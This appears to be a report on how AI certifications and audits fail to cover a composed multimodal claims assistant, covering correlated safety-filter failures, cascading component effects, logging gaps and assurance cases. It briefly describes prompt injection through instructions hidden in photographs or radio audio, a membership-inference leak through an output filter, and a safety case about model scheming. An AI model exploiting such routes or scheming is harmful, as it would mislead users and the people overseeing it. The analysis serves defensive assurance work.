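| HITRUST AI security | An application and its AI platform | Providers of working AI systems | Allows inherited controls | Tied to the underlying HITRUST assessment |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent | Firms that offer agents | Leaves general IT security to other schemes | Depends on the edition, such as Q2 2026 |

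### Tests of images, audio and video

None of the general schemes sets a pass mark for how a service handles pictures or sound. A SOC 2 auditor might check that the software firm tests its assistant before each release, but SOC 2 does not require those tests to include photographs of wheels. ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves the firm to decide which tests its risks call for. AIC4 comes somewhat closer because it requires providers to analyse a lack of robustness and describe their service's limits. Its examples include images and speech as inputs, but not generated pictures, voices or video.

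AIUC-1 may suit such tests better because it covers how agents behave. Bregkou describes it by type of risk and does not mention types of content. A buyer of a certified voice agent should ask whether testers spoke to it with background noise, such as a radio, or only typed.

Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video, holds certificates for the management standards ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701. The company also checks requests before it generates a video, which could do much more to prevent an abusive deepfake. The certificates do not give the figures a customer would need to judge that check, namely how many prohibited requests it stops and how many legitimate ones it blocks.

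Some certifiers examine the AI systems themselves. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) is a press release about TRUSTED AI, a certification scheme from a joint venture of the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA, a software research centre and the University of Linz. International guidance for such schemes is still in progress. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) lists a draft that was open for comment until November 3. For now, an insurer considering a certified system would have to ask which inputs the certifier tried and what error rate it accepted.

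### Reading two scope statements

The model developer OpenAI lists eight business products against SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701 in its *Product compliance status* (2026), dated July 28. Its API platform has a tick for all three. A software firm that builds on the API can reasonably conclude that independent auditors have assessed security and privacy controls on the platform.

The insurer cannot conclude that every OpenAI product has the same coverage. The table omits the consumer version of ChatGPT, and it shows ticks for only two of the three frameworks for OpenAI Presence, a managed platform for voice and chat agents. Presence is the product most like the claims assistant, so an insurer that chose it because of the API's certificates would be relying on coverage listed for a different product.

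The table has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, which is a reason to ask OpenAI about that certificate but doesn't prove that OpenAI lacks it. OpenAI defines a tick as "publicly supported or in scope", so a customer would need the audit report or certificate to tell which applies. The certificate's date also matters. An undated notice on OpenAI's trust portal describes an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, so an old copy could have a narrower scope than the current table shows.

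The table also lists products rather than model versions, and it offers no evidence that a particular model refuses harmful requests or reads photographs correctly. An audit of OpenAI's API does not cover the same model on Azure, where Microsoft runs it. The US government authorisation for OpenAI's API applies only to supported models and methods at a designated government address, so it does not cover requests that an agency sends to the ordinary address.

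In October 2025, the certification body A-LIGN (2025) confirmed that Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work, had an AI management system meeting ISO/IEC 42001. The scope includes all the company's AI-based automation products, its agents, its own models and third-party language models from Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex, AWS Bedrock and AWS SageMaker.

This scope statement is broad and unusually informative. A buyer can conclude that it covers Automation Anywhere's management of the outside models, which should include how the company chooses suppliers and deals with their risks. The certificate applies only to Automation Anywhere's management system, though a hurried reader could easily take the list of names to mean that A-LIGN had audited Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It does not cover how those three companies run their models or show that any of the models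 gives good answers.

Public registers can be less helpful than the certificates. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an ISO/IEC 42001 entry and its date but no scope text. Anthropic presents its certificates in an article about its commercial products and covers its consumer products separately, so a buyer should request the certificate itself to check which products it covers. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) shows a Level 1 self-assessment that uses the general cloud questionnaire. A buyer who sees both companies in the register might wrongly think they passed the same examination.

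### What the overlap percentages measure

The Cloud Security Alliance published version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix with comparisons to five other frameworks. For each of the matrix's 247 controls, it judged whether each framework covers the control fully (no gap), partly, or not at all (full gap).

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
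| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1, Q2 2026 | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| US NIST AI risk framework and its generative AI profile | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

Each percentage is a share of the matrix's controls. The 20% for the EU AI Act means that the Act fully covers 50 of them. The figure does not measure how much of the Act a firm using the matrix has complied with, or how secure a firm complying with the Act is. Duties in the Act that fall outside the matrix do not affect it. Bregkou attributes the gaps in coverage largely to infrastructure, since the Act has no detailed rules on matters such as data centres.

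The comparison is also between texts, so a "no gap" result for ISO/IEC 42001 means only that the standard addresses the control's subject. An auditor may not have tested that control at a given firm. The comparison gives every control equal weight, whether it covers prompt injection or office security.

AIC4 contains only AI criteria, while the matrix includes many ordinary security controls, so the 85% for AIC4 probably also counts C5, which AIC4 builds on. Bregkou describes the pair as cloud security controls extended for AI. If an insurer's supplier had an AIC4 report but no C5 report, coverage would probably be far below 85%. The figure also does not measure how well AIC4's 2021 criteria suit a generative model.

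AIUC-1's low figure is mostly by design. Of its 104 full gaps, 97 are in areas intentionally left to other standards, such as physical security and human resources. Without those 97, AIUC-1 would fully cover 70 of the remaining 150 controls, or 47%, and miss seven entirely. The seven include a specific control against prompt injection and a list of the components that make up a service, both of which would be useful to the insurer.

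A firm also cannot add the percentages together, because the two standards may cover some of the same controls. ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the controls and AIUC-1 covers 70. Their combined coverage could be anywhere from 59%, if all 70 are among the 145, to 87% (215 controls), if none are. Only the control-by-control comparison can establish the actual figure.

### A precedent for linked certificates

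The UK's certification scheme for digital identity services has rules for a problem much like the insurer's. One company builds an identity-checking service, and another offers it under its own brand. The government's *Certification Scheme Requirements for Conformity Assessment Bodies* calls this white labelling and refers to the original as the underpinning service.

Either company can apply for a certificate for the branded version. The company that holds the certificate is liable for following the scheme's rules, unless a contract or other binding arrangement transfers that liability. The certifier must check that the agreement between the two companies assigns responsibility for the scheme's requirements. The original provider must also have a way to stop its partners from misrepresenting their certified status. To check this, the certifier samples at least five of the provider's contracts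 or 10%, whichever is greater, including the oldest and the newest. It also samples the partners' advertising.

The branded service's certificate must name the original provider, the underlying service and the expiry date of that service's certificate, so a customer can see the dependency without asking. If the claims assistant had such a certificate, a driver who knew only the insurer's name could find the software firm behind the assistant.

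The certifier confirms every year that the original service's certificate is still valid. The rule ties this check to the anniversary of the branded service's certificate, but its example uses the anniversary of the original's. The company seeking the branded certificate also needs its own procedure for monitoring the original's status, so it should not have to wait for the annual check to discover a problem.

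Under the strictest rule, when the original service loses its certificate, the certifier must treat this as a major failure by every branded service that depends on it and suspend their certificates. In the scheme's example, a service loses its certificate on January 1, so the certifier suspends a second company's branded version. Both come off the public register. The original regains its certificate on January 15 and the branded version the next day, and both can then apply to return to the register. If the repair had taken more than 30 days, the second company would have had to apply for certification again.

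An AI scheme could adopt much of this, particularly the named supplier and the automatic suspension. But the identity scheme has the advantage that both certificates refer to the same rules. The claims assistant's developer might have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, its host a C5 report and the software firm a SOC 2 report, with no common requirement to link them. Suspension also depends on the supplier losing its certificate. A cloud company that replaced the assistant's model with a worse one could keep its certificate, and the certificates that relied on it would not be suspended.

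Automatic suspension would also have much wider effects in a market with so few large hosts. If a major cloud company lost its certificate, thousands of applications could lose theirs at once, including many with no fault of their own. Certifiers might therefore be reluctant to act against the host, so an AI scheme would probably need a grace period for integrators to move to another host or show that the failure did not affect them.

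## Why separate certificates do not add up to assurance for the whole service

Suppose the insurer compares the scopes of the claims assistant's certificates in December 2026. All five firms, including the insurer, have a genuine and current certificate or report.

| Firm | Certificate or report | What the auditor examined | Date or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How it manages the development and release of its models | November 2025 |
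| Vehicle specialist | ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Security of the photographs it collects and labels | February 2026 |
| Cloud company | C5 Type 2 report | Security of its hosting platform, including its procedure for changes | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Software firm | SOC 2 Type II report, with the cloud company carved out | Security of the application, including logins and releases | January to June 2026 |
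| Insurer | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a user of AI | How it approves AI suppliers and handles complaints | March 2026 |

The developer has also published refusal rates on typed requests and photographs for the version of its model that it released in January. The specialist fine-tuned that version in February, and the cloud company compressed the tuned model to four bits per weight in April. The software firm moved to a newer version in September.

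### What the five auditors left out

Nobody repeated the developer's refusal tests after the specialist fine-tuned the model. The specialist's auditor checked who could open the training photographs and had no reason to ask what the model had learned from them. The software firm tests every release with harmful requests, but only as typed text. If a customer photographs a handwritten note asking how to fake a neck injury, the insurer has no test result showing whether the assistant would refuse.

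The cloud company's engineers followed their procedure when they compressed the model. A second engineer approved the change, and the team could reverse it. The cloud company's auditor reported this correctly, but the procedure did not require anyone to test the model on photographs of wheels. The specialist had measured accuracy before the compression, and the software firm's auditor had left the cloud company out of its audit.

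Photographs pass through the developer's filter, the cloud company's filter and a third in the software firm's application. All three check for written instructions, but none checks the sound in a customer's recording for a voice on the radio.

The cloud company's filter and the software firm's drawing code also conflict, even though both work as documented. The filter removes pictures that show blood. If a driver with a cut hand photographs a bent wheel, and a bloodstained airbag is visible through the open door, the filter removes the picture and returns an empty list of damaged parts. The drawing code colours only the parts on the list, so the driver receives a picture with nothing coloured in and concludes that the car is fit to drive.

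All the audit periods had ended by the time of the September update, and the certificates stayed valid after it. But the developer's refusal rates, the specialist's accuracy figures and most of the software firm's release tests apply to a model that no longer answers customers.

None of the auditors made a mistake. The insurer could ask the specialist and the cloud company to widen their scopes, which would probably expose the untested refusals and the compression. Wider scopes would not expose the blood filter problem, because it arises only when the cloud company's output reaches the software firm's code.

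### How components change one another's effects

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh call this kind of interaction a cascade. Each component changes what the next one receives, and the changes can reinforce, weaken or cancel one another. The paper describes five kinds of transformation, all of which occur in the claims assistant.

| Transformation | What it does | In the claims assistant |
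|---|---|---|
| Augmentative | Adds information or abilities | The lookup that fetches the customer's policy |
| Behavioural | Changes how the model processes information | The specialist's fine-tuning and the standing instructions |
| End-user contextual | Adds information about the individual user | Notes from the customer's earlier conversations |
| Restrictive | Removes or suppresses content | The filter that removes pictures showing blood |
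| Presentational | Changes the format of the result | The code that colours in damaged parts |

Neumann and Singh give the example of an employee who tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another supplier's classifier then labels this a mental health crisis, so the model writes a crisis response and the company ends up with a formal report about ordinary stress. A test of the classifier on the original sentence might have found nothing wrong, because the added messages changed the classifier's input.

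Researchers who test one component usually hold the others fixed to isolate its effect. This is good experimental practice, but it removes the interactions between components. Testing the whole application includes these interactions, and a tester might well notice a damaged car with nothing coloured in. But the tester could not tell from the picture whether the model, the filter or the drawing code was responsible. The tester would also miss the fault if no test photograph showed blood, because the filter acts only on photographs that do.

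Neumann and Singh's paper gives a reason to look for cascades, but it does not estimate the risk because it does not measure how often they cause harm. Current evaluations seem poorly suited to finding them. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) examined measures used in AI ethics evaluations and found that most target isolated components, particularly the model or its outputs.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) also gives a formal argument that separate checks cannot be enough. It proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden outcome alone, can reach it together if the outcome requires a combination of their abilities. For example, if one agent can read policies but not send messages, and another can send messages but has no access to policies, neither can leak a customer's address alone. They can do so together if the first can pass text to the second. The proof's counterexample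 is deliberately simple and establishes only that harm is possible.

### Guarantees that fail in combination

Even a mathematical guarantee about one component may not hold for the whole service. Zhou and colleagues give an example from differential privacy, a training method that limits how much anyone can learn from a model's outputs about any single training record. The limit applies only to the model, and an output filter can undermine it.

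Suppose the specialist trains the model with differential privacy on old accident reports, and the software firm adds a filter that blocks any answer repeating a training document. A stranger who suspects that a neighbour's report was in the training data could ask the assistant to repeat a passage from it. If the filter blocks the passage, the stranger learns that the report was in the training data. The specialist's privacy calculation was correct for the model, but it did not cover the filter, which the software firm had added to protect privacy.

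Researchers have done little work on such combinations. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, only seven span more than one layer of the service, and each deals with a single security goal. None tests how protections at different layers work together. For instance, nobody had tested whether a model in a protected area of a chip still keeps customers' prompts private when customers share a cache. The review does not include every study in the field, but it is broad enough to suggest that an auditor would have trouble finding a standard test for combined protections.

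### The arithmetic of layered filters

Firms often justify several filters by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose each of the assistant's three filters misses 5% of photographs with hidden instructions. If the filters fail independently, the share that passes all three is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

If three firms each run a filter that misses 5% of hostile photographs, the number that get past all three depends on whether the filters miss the same ones. Out of 8,000 hostile photographs, about one would get through if the misses were independent, but 400 would if the same photographs defeated every filter. Each firm could truthfully report a 5% miss rate in either case.

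Real filters usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two filters that examine the same input:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the filters' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each filter misses 5% of the items it should catch and the misses are uncorrelated, 1 such item in 400 passes both filters. If the correlation is 0.43, about 1 in 44 does.

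*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safety checks on AI agents fail together, using 560 proposed actions that the checks should have blocked. Some checks were AI models acting as judges, and one was a set of 174 fixed rules that searched the text of each action for dangerous patterns. The median correlation between pairs of AI judges was 0.43 when only an outright block counted as a catch.

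Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, counting an escalation to a person as a catch. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but the actual overlap was 5.2%. The fixed rules missed 13.4% alone but only 1.3% when combined with one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

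n = ln(P) ÷ ln(g)

*P* is the share that every layer misses, and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the assistant's filters, *n* is 3 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Under the stricter definition of a catch, pairs of AI judges were equivalent to between 1.22 and 1.44 independent layers, and the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09.

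Buying the second judge from a different company helped little, since pairs that included a judge from a third vendor scored about the same as pairs from one vendor. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made similar errors on 568 forecasting questions, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar problem that software engineers discovered long before language models. Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard problems.

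The insurer should therefore not assume that three filters from three firms give three layers of protection. If all three are neural networks trained on similar pictures, they may all miss faint handwriting on creased paper. Code that restricts each policy lookup to the logged-in customer is more likely to fail on different occasions from the filters, because it does not read the photograph.

Yang's results cover only text actions that nobody had revised to defeat the checks. The data were too few to prove that the rules and judges fail independently. Independence also helps little if a layer is weak. The rules, for example, missed 52.9% of one set of cases that they were not designed for.

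The miss rate also depends on how evaluators count referrals. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person. Its miss rate is 1.4% if people stop all 47 and 9.8% if they stop none. An insurer whose claims handler has 400 approvals a day should probably use the second figure.

### A test for shared failures

To find out which case applies, the software firm would run all three filters on the same set of hostile photographs and record each filter's decisions separately. The service's ordinary logs are not enough, because a photograph blocked by one filter may never reach the others. The cloud company would also have to reveal its filter's decision on each photograph.

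In a test of 1,000 photographs, each filter should miss about 50. If all three miss the same 50, using three filters is no better than using one. If their misses are independent, probably no photograph will get past all three. That result would rule out complete overlap, but it would not confirm a rate of 1 in 8,000. When a test of *N* items finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *N*, at 95% confidence, which is 1 in 333 for 1,000 photographs. The firm would need to test about 24,000 photographs without a failure to support the claim of 1 in 8,000.

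The firm should also include honest photographs, because extra filters can block more customers. If each filter wrongly blocks 2% of honest photographs, all three together could block between 2% and 6%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards around small, older open-weight models, the results of separate tests predicted that the combination would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

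The test then needs an attacker who can revise each photograph after seeing whether it worked. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that results for separate filters do not predict what such an attacker can achieve against the assembled service. In their tests, the only highly effective safeguard let through 3% of attacks from one automated attacker and 19% from another.

### When the responsible firm lacks the evidence

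Suppose a driver complains in late October about advice the assistant gave on September 10, and the insurer has to answer the complaint. The software firm was moving customers to the new model during the first half of September, and its log contains only the photograph, the spoken reply and the product's name. The cloud company deleted its records after 30 days. Nobody can determine which model gave the advice, so the insurer cannot tell whether the fault still exists.

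*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes such gaps as common. Firms that connect an AI service to their own systems often log inputs and outputs, but may not log the model version, retrieved documents, settings or any later processing. Jankov and Piernot conclude that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

Even a careful customer can be wrong about which model version it is using. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one set of tests and received the older Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field in each reply that named the model served. A firm that did not save this field would have attributed the older model's answers to the newer one.

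*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a minimum record for AI-generated material in high-stakes decisions: the model and prompt versions, identifiers for the retrieved documents and any changes people made. A record for the claims assistant would also need to include the adapter, the numerical precision, the size of the photograph after processing and each filter's decision. Most of these are short codes, so storing them would cost little.

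### What the firms need to tell one another

No firm can make this record alone, so some information has to pass along the chain.

| Information | Who provides it | What it should contain | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | Developer, specialist and cloud company | A code for the exact weights, adapter, precision and filter settings, attached to each answer | Linking a complaint to the configuration that caused it |
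| Test results | Developer and specialist | Failure rates for text, images and speech, with the number of cases and the version tested | Checking whether the results apply to the model in use |
| Component list | Every supplier | Each model, adapter, dataset, filter and software library, with its version and supplier | Finding out who is affected when a part proves faulty |
| Incident notice | Whoever discovers the fault | What failed, in which versions, since when, and what to do for now | Switching off a feature before more people are harmed |

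A component list is especially useful for a multimodal service because one product name can cover several networks. If the developer finds that one version of its image encoder misreads wet metal, the software firm can check its list for that version instead of asking every supplier. But the list doesn't describe how the parts interact, so it could include both the blood filter and the drawing code and still not reveal the false all-clear.

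Incident notices have to travel in both directions. Unless the insurer passes on complaints, the developer may never learn that its encoder failed.

Suppliers have two reasonable objections to sharing more. The first is privacy. A full record of a failed request could contain a driver's face, voice, number plate and injuries, and giving all five firms a copy would create four more to protect. In most cases the firms can exchange the version identifiers and a request number while one firm keeps the photograph. If the developer needs the picture to repair an encoder, the insurer could ask the driver's permission or crop out everything except the wheel.

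The second objection is that disclosure could expose trade secrets or weaken security. Neumann and Singh suggest selective disclosure for details that could help attackers, such as safety instructions, much as developers may leave some weaknesses out of public documents. But these concerns are a poor reason to withhold a version identifier or a failure rate. The cloud company can disclose that it uses four-bit weights without revealing how its compression software works.

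### Testing the finished service

The most direct remedy is to test the assistant as customers use it, with photographs and recordings that pass through the real filters, the compressed model and the final display. Such testing could have found all four problems in the example if the test set had included harmful requests in photographs, pictures with blood and speech from a radio.

Even a small firm can afford a useful test. An engineer who needs two minutes to judge each answer can check the answers for 500 photographs in about 17 hours, plus the time to collect the photographs. If none of the 500 answers contains dangerous advice, the assistant's true rate of such advice on similar photographs is probably below 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may still be too high for a service that advises thousands of drivers, and showing a much lower rate would take far more photographs.

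The test's main weakness is that it finds faults without showing what caused them. The software firm can reduce this problem by saving the result after each stage, such as the cloud company's list of damaged parts, but it cannot save results that its suppliers do not reveal. The test results also apply only to the configuration tested and the situations the testers thought of.

### A safety argument with named assumptions

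Engineers in aviation, railways and other safety-critical industries often write an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. For the claims assistant, the main claim might be that the assistant does not tell people to drive dangerously damaged cars. The argument would include each firm's assumptions about the others.

| Boundary | Assumption | Evidence |
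|---|---|---|
| Developer to specialist | The published refusal rates are for the version that the specialist received | Matching version identifiers |
| Specialist to cloud company | The model will run at the precision at which the specialist tested it | The cloud company's configuration record, or new tests |
| Cloud company to software firm | A blocked photograph produces an error, never an empty list | A test with blocked photographs |
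| Software firm to insurer | A person will contact any customer whose photograph the assistant could not assess | Records of response times |

Looking for evidence for the third assumption would have exposed the conflict over the blood filter. Moghaddam would enforce this habit with software that accepts a claim only if it has evidence or is labelled as an assumption for a person to approve. An argument of this kind also helps when something changes. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes how a firm can trace every claim that depended on a condition a supplier has altered. The specialist's accuracy claim would have lost its support on the day in April when the cloud company compressed the model.

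Developers could make such arguments much easier to write. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse a Google DeepMind safety case on behalf of an invented robot maker that wanted to write its software with an agent based on Gemini 2.5. In that case, which was already published, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims.

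That case was of limited use to the customer. It covered only use inside Google and relied partly on Google's own oversight. As Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues put it, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The case also concerned harm that reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while the robot maker wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Some objections to Google's argument also remained unanswered.

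Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers supply a safety case for the model as a component, stating the conditions under which the case holds and what integrators must do. Suppliers of safety-related parts for cars and railways already do something similar. The vehicle specialist could learn from such a document, for example, that the developer's refusal rates hold only if nobody trains the model further.

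A team of four, with a research leader and the developer of the method, spent 12 weeks on the trial, which also included a second, very different case. The team stresses that a real assessment with real evidence would take much more effort. The result was still useful, because it changed the team's decision from deploying the agent to developing better controls first. A small software firm could not do this much work for every product, but it could produce a one-page table of assumptions.

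A well-organised argument can also be wrong. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that firms increasingly use AI to write these arguments, which may then look coherent without anyone understanding them. Methods for combining the arguments about several components are also immature. *CUBICS* (2026) provides a way to record each machine-learning component's assumptions and guarantees in a form that others could use, but tests this only on individual components and leaves combinations for future work.

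### Certification for composed applications

A certification scheme could require an outside body to check the whole application. *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that covers the model's original training, its adaptation, its responses in use and the finished output, such as a file or a decision.

The certifier first lists the acceptable ways the application could behave, a check for each, and rules for which check comes next. An accredited laboratory carries out the checks. The certificate includes both this plan and the behaviour the laboratory confirmed, so a buyer can learn much more from it than from a scope statement.

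Bena and colleagues tried the scheme on an application that examines the security of cloud systems. The application has three modules: one recommends inspection tools, one writes the files needed to run them, and one explains the results to users.

- For the recommendation module, they checked whether the order of a list affected which tools the model chose. With four different models, shuffling the list changed between 52% and 76% of the choices on average. The certifier has to decide how much of this to tolerate.
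- The explanation module failed its readability test at all four levels of detail in the instructions. Its sentences were simple enough, but it used too many unfamiliar words.
- The module that writes files passed at all four levels with the model Qwen3-Coder, and at two of the four with the older CodeLlama.

The criterion CodeLlama passed is unsuitable for a claims assistant. A module passed if at least one of its ten files contained the required security settings, and at one level only one of the ten did. A developer who can pick the best of ten files might accept this, but a driver gets only one answer from the claims assistant. An insurer would need a scheme that limits the proportion of bad answers.

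The researchers also certified the three modules separately, with different properties and models, so the experiment does not test for cascades. If the application chose the wrong inspection tool, the user would get a misleading picture of the system's security, even if the application ran the tool securely and explained its result in plain words. The scheme could include checks on the connected modules, but somebody would have to design them.

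Bena and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme has little real-world applicability so far. The certifier has to define every acceptable behaviour by hand, which would be a large task for an assistant that handles photographs, speech and generated pictures. If the developer keeps its training secret, the certifier must rely on documents or leave that dimension out. Leaving it out would have the same weakness as a carve-out.

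### Reassessment after changes

All three remedies produce evidence that can go out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which draws on 112 earlier studies, contrasts AI with aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification. Fine-tuning, new data and access to new tools can invalidate earlier evidence about an AI system. The paper recommends that safety cases specify which changes require an update, so that updates don't wait until the next annual audit.

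For the claims assistant, the contracts could set these triggers:

| Change | Who gives notice | What the firms repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the base model | Developer | All tests, after the specialist has tuned the new version |
| New training photographs or a new adapter | Specialist | Refusals in text, images and speech, and accuracy on damaged wheels |
| Different precision, serving software or filter | Cloud company | Accuracy on difficult photographs, and the joint test of the filters |
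| New instructions, tool or source of documents | Software firm | Tests with planted instructions, and every task that uses the new part |
| New purpose or group of customers | Insurer | The safety argument, starting from its main claim |

The time spent on testing depends on how often the parts change. If something changes every three weeks, repeating the 500-photograph test each time would take an engineer about 290 hours a year. The software firm could begin with 50 of the hardest photographs and run the full set only if the results differ or the model itself is new. But even if the service passed on all 50, its true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, so the short test would catch only large changes.

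Triggers for retesting also depend on the cloud company telling the software firm about changes, and it may not think a new compression method is worth mentioning. Monthly checks with the same photographs would catch some unannounced changes, and version identifiers would catch more if the cloud company reports them honestly. The contract should require notice far enough ahead of a change to run the tests before it takes effect. If the cloud company will agree only to tell customers afterwards, the software firm can have claims handlers review the assistant's damage assessments until the tests are complete.
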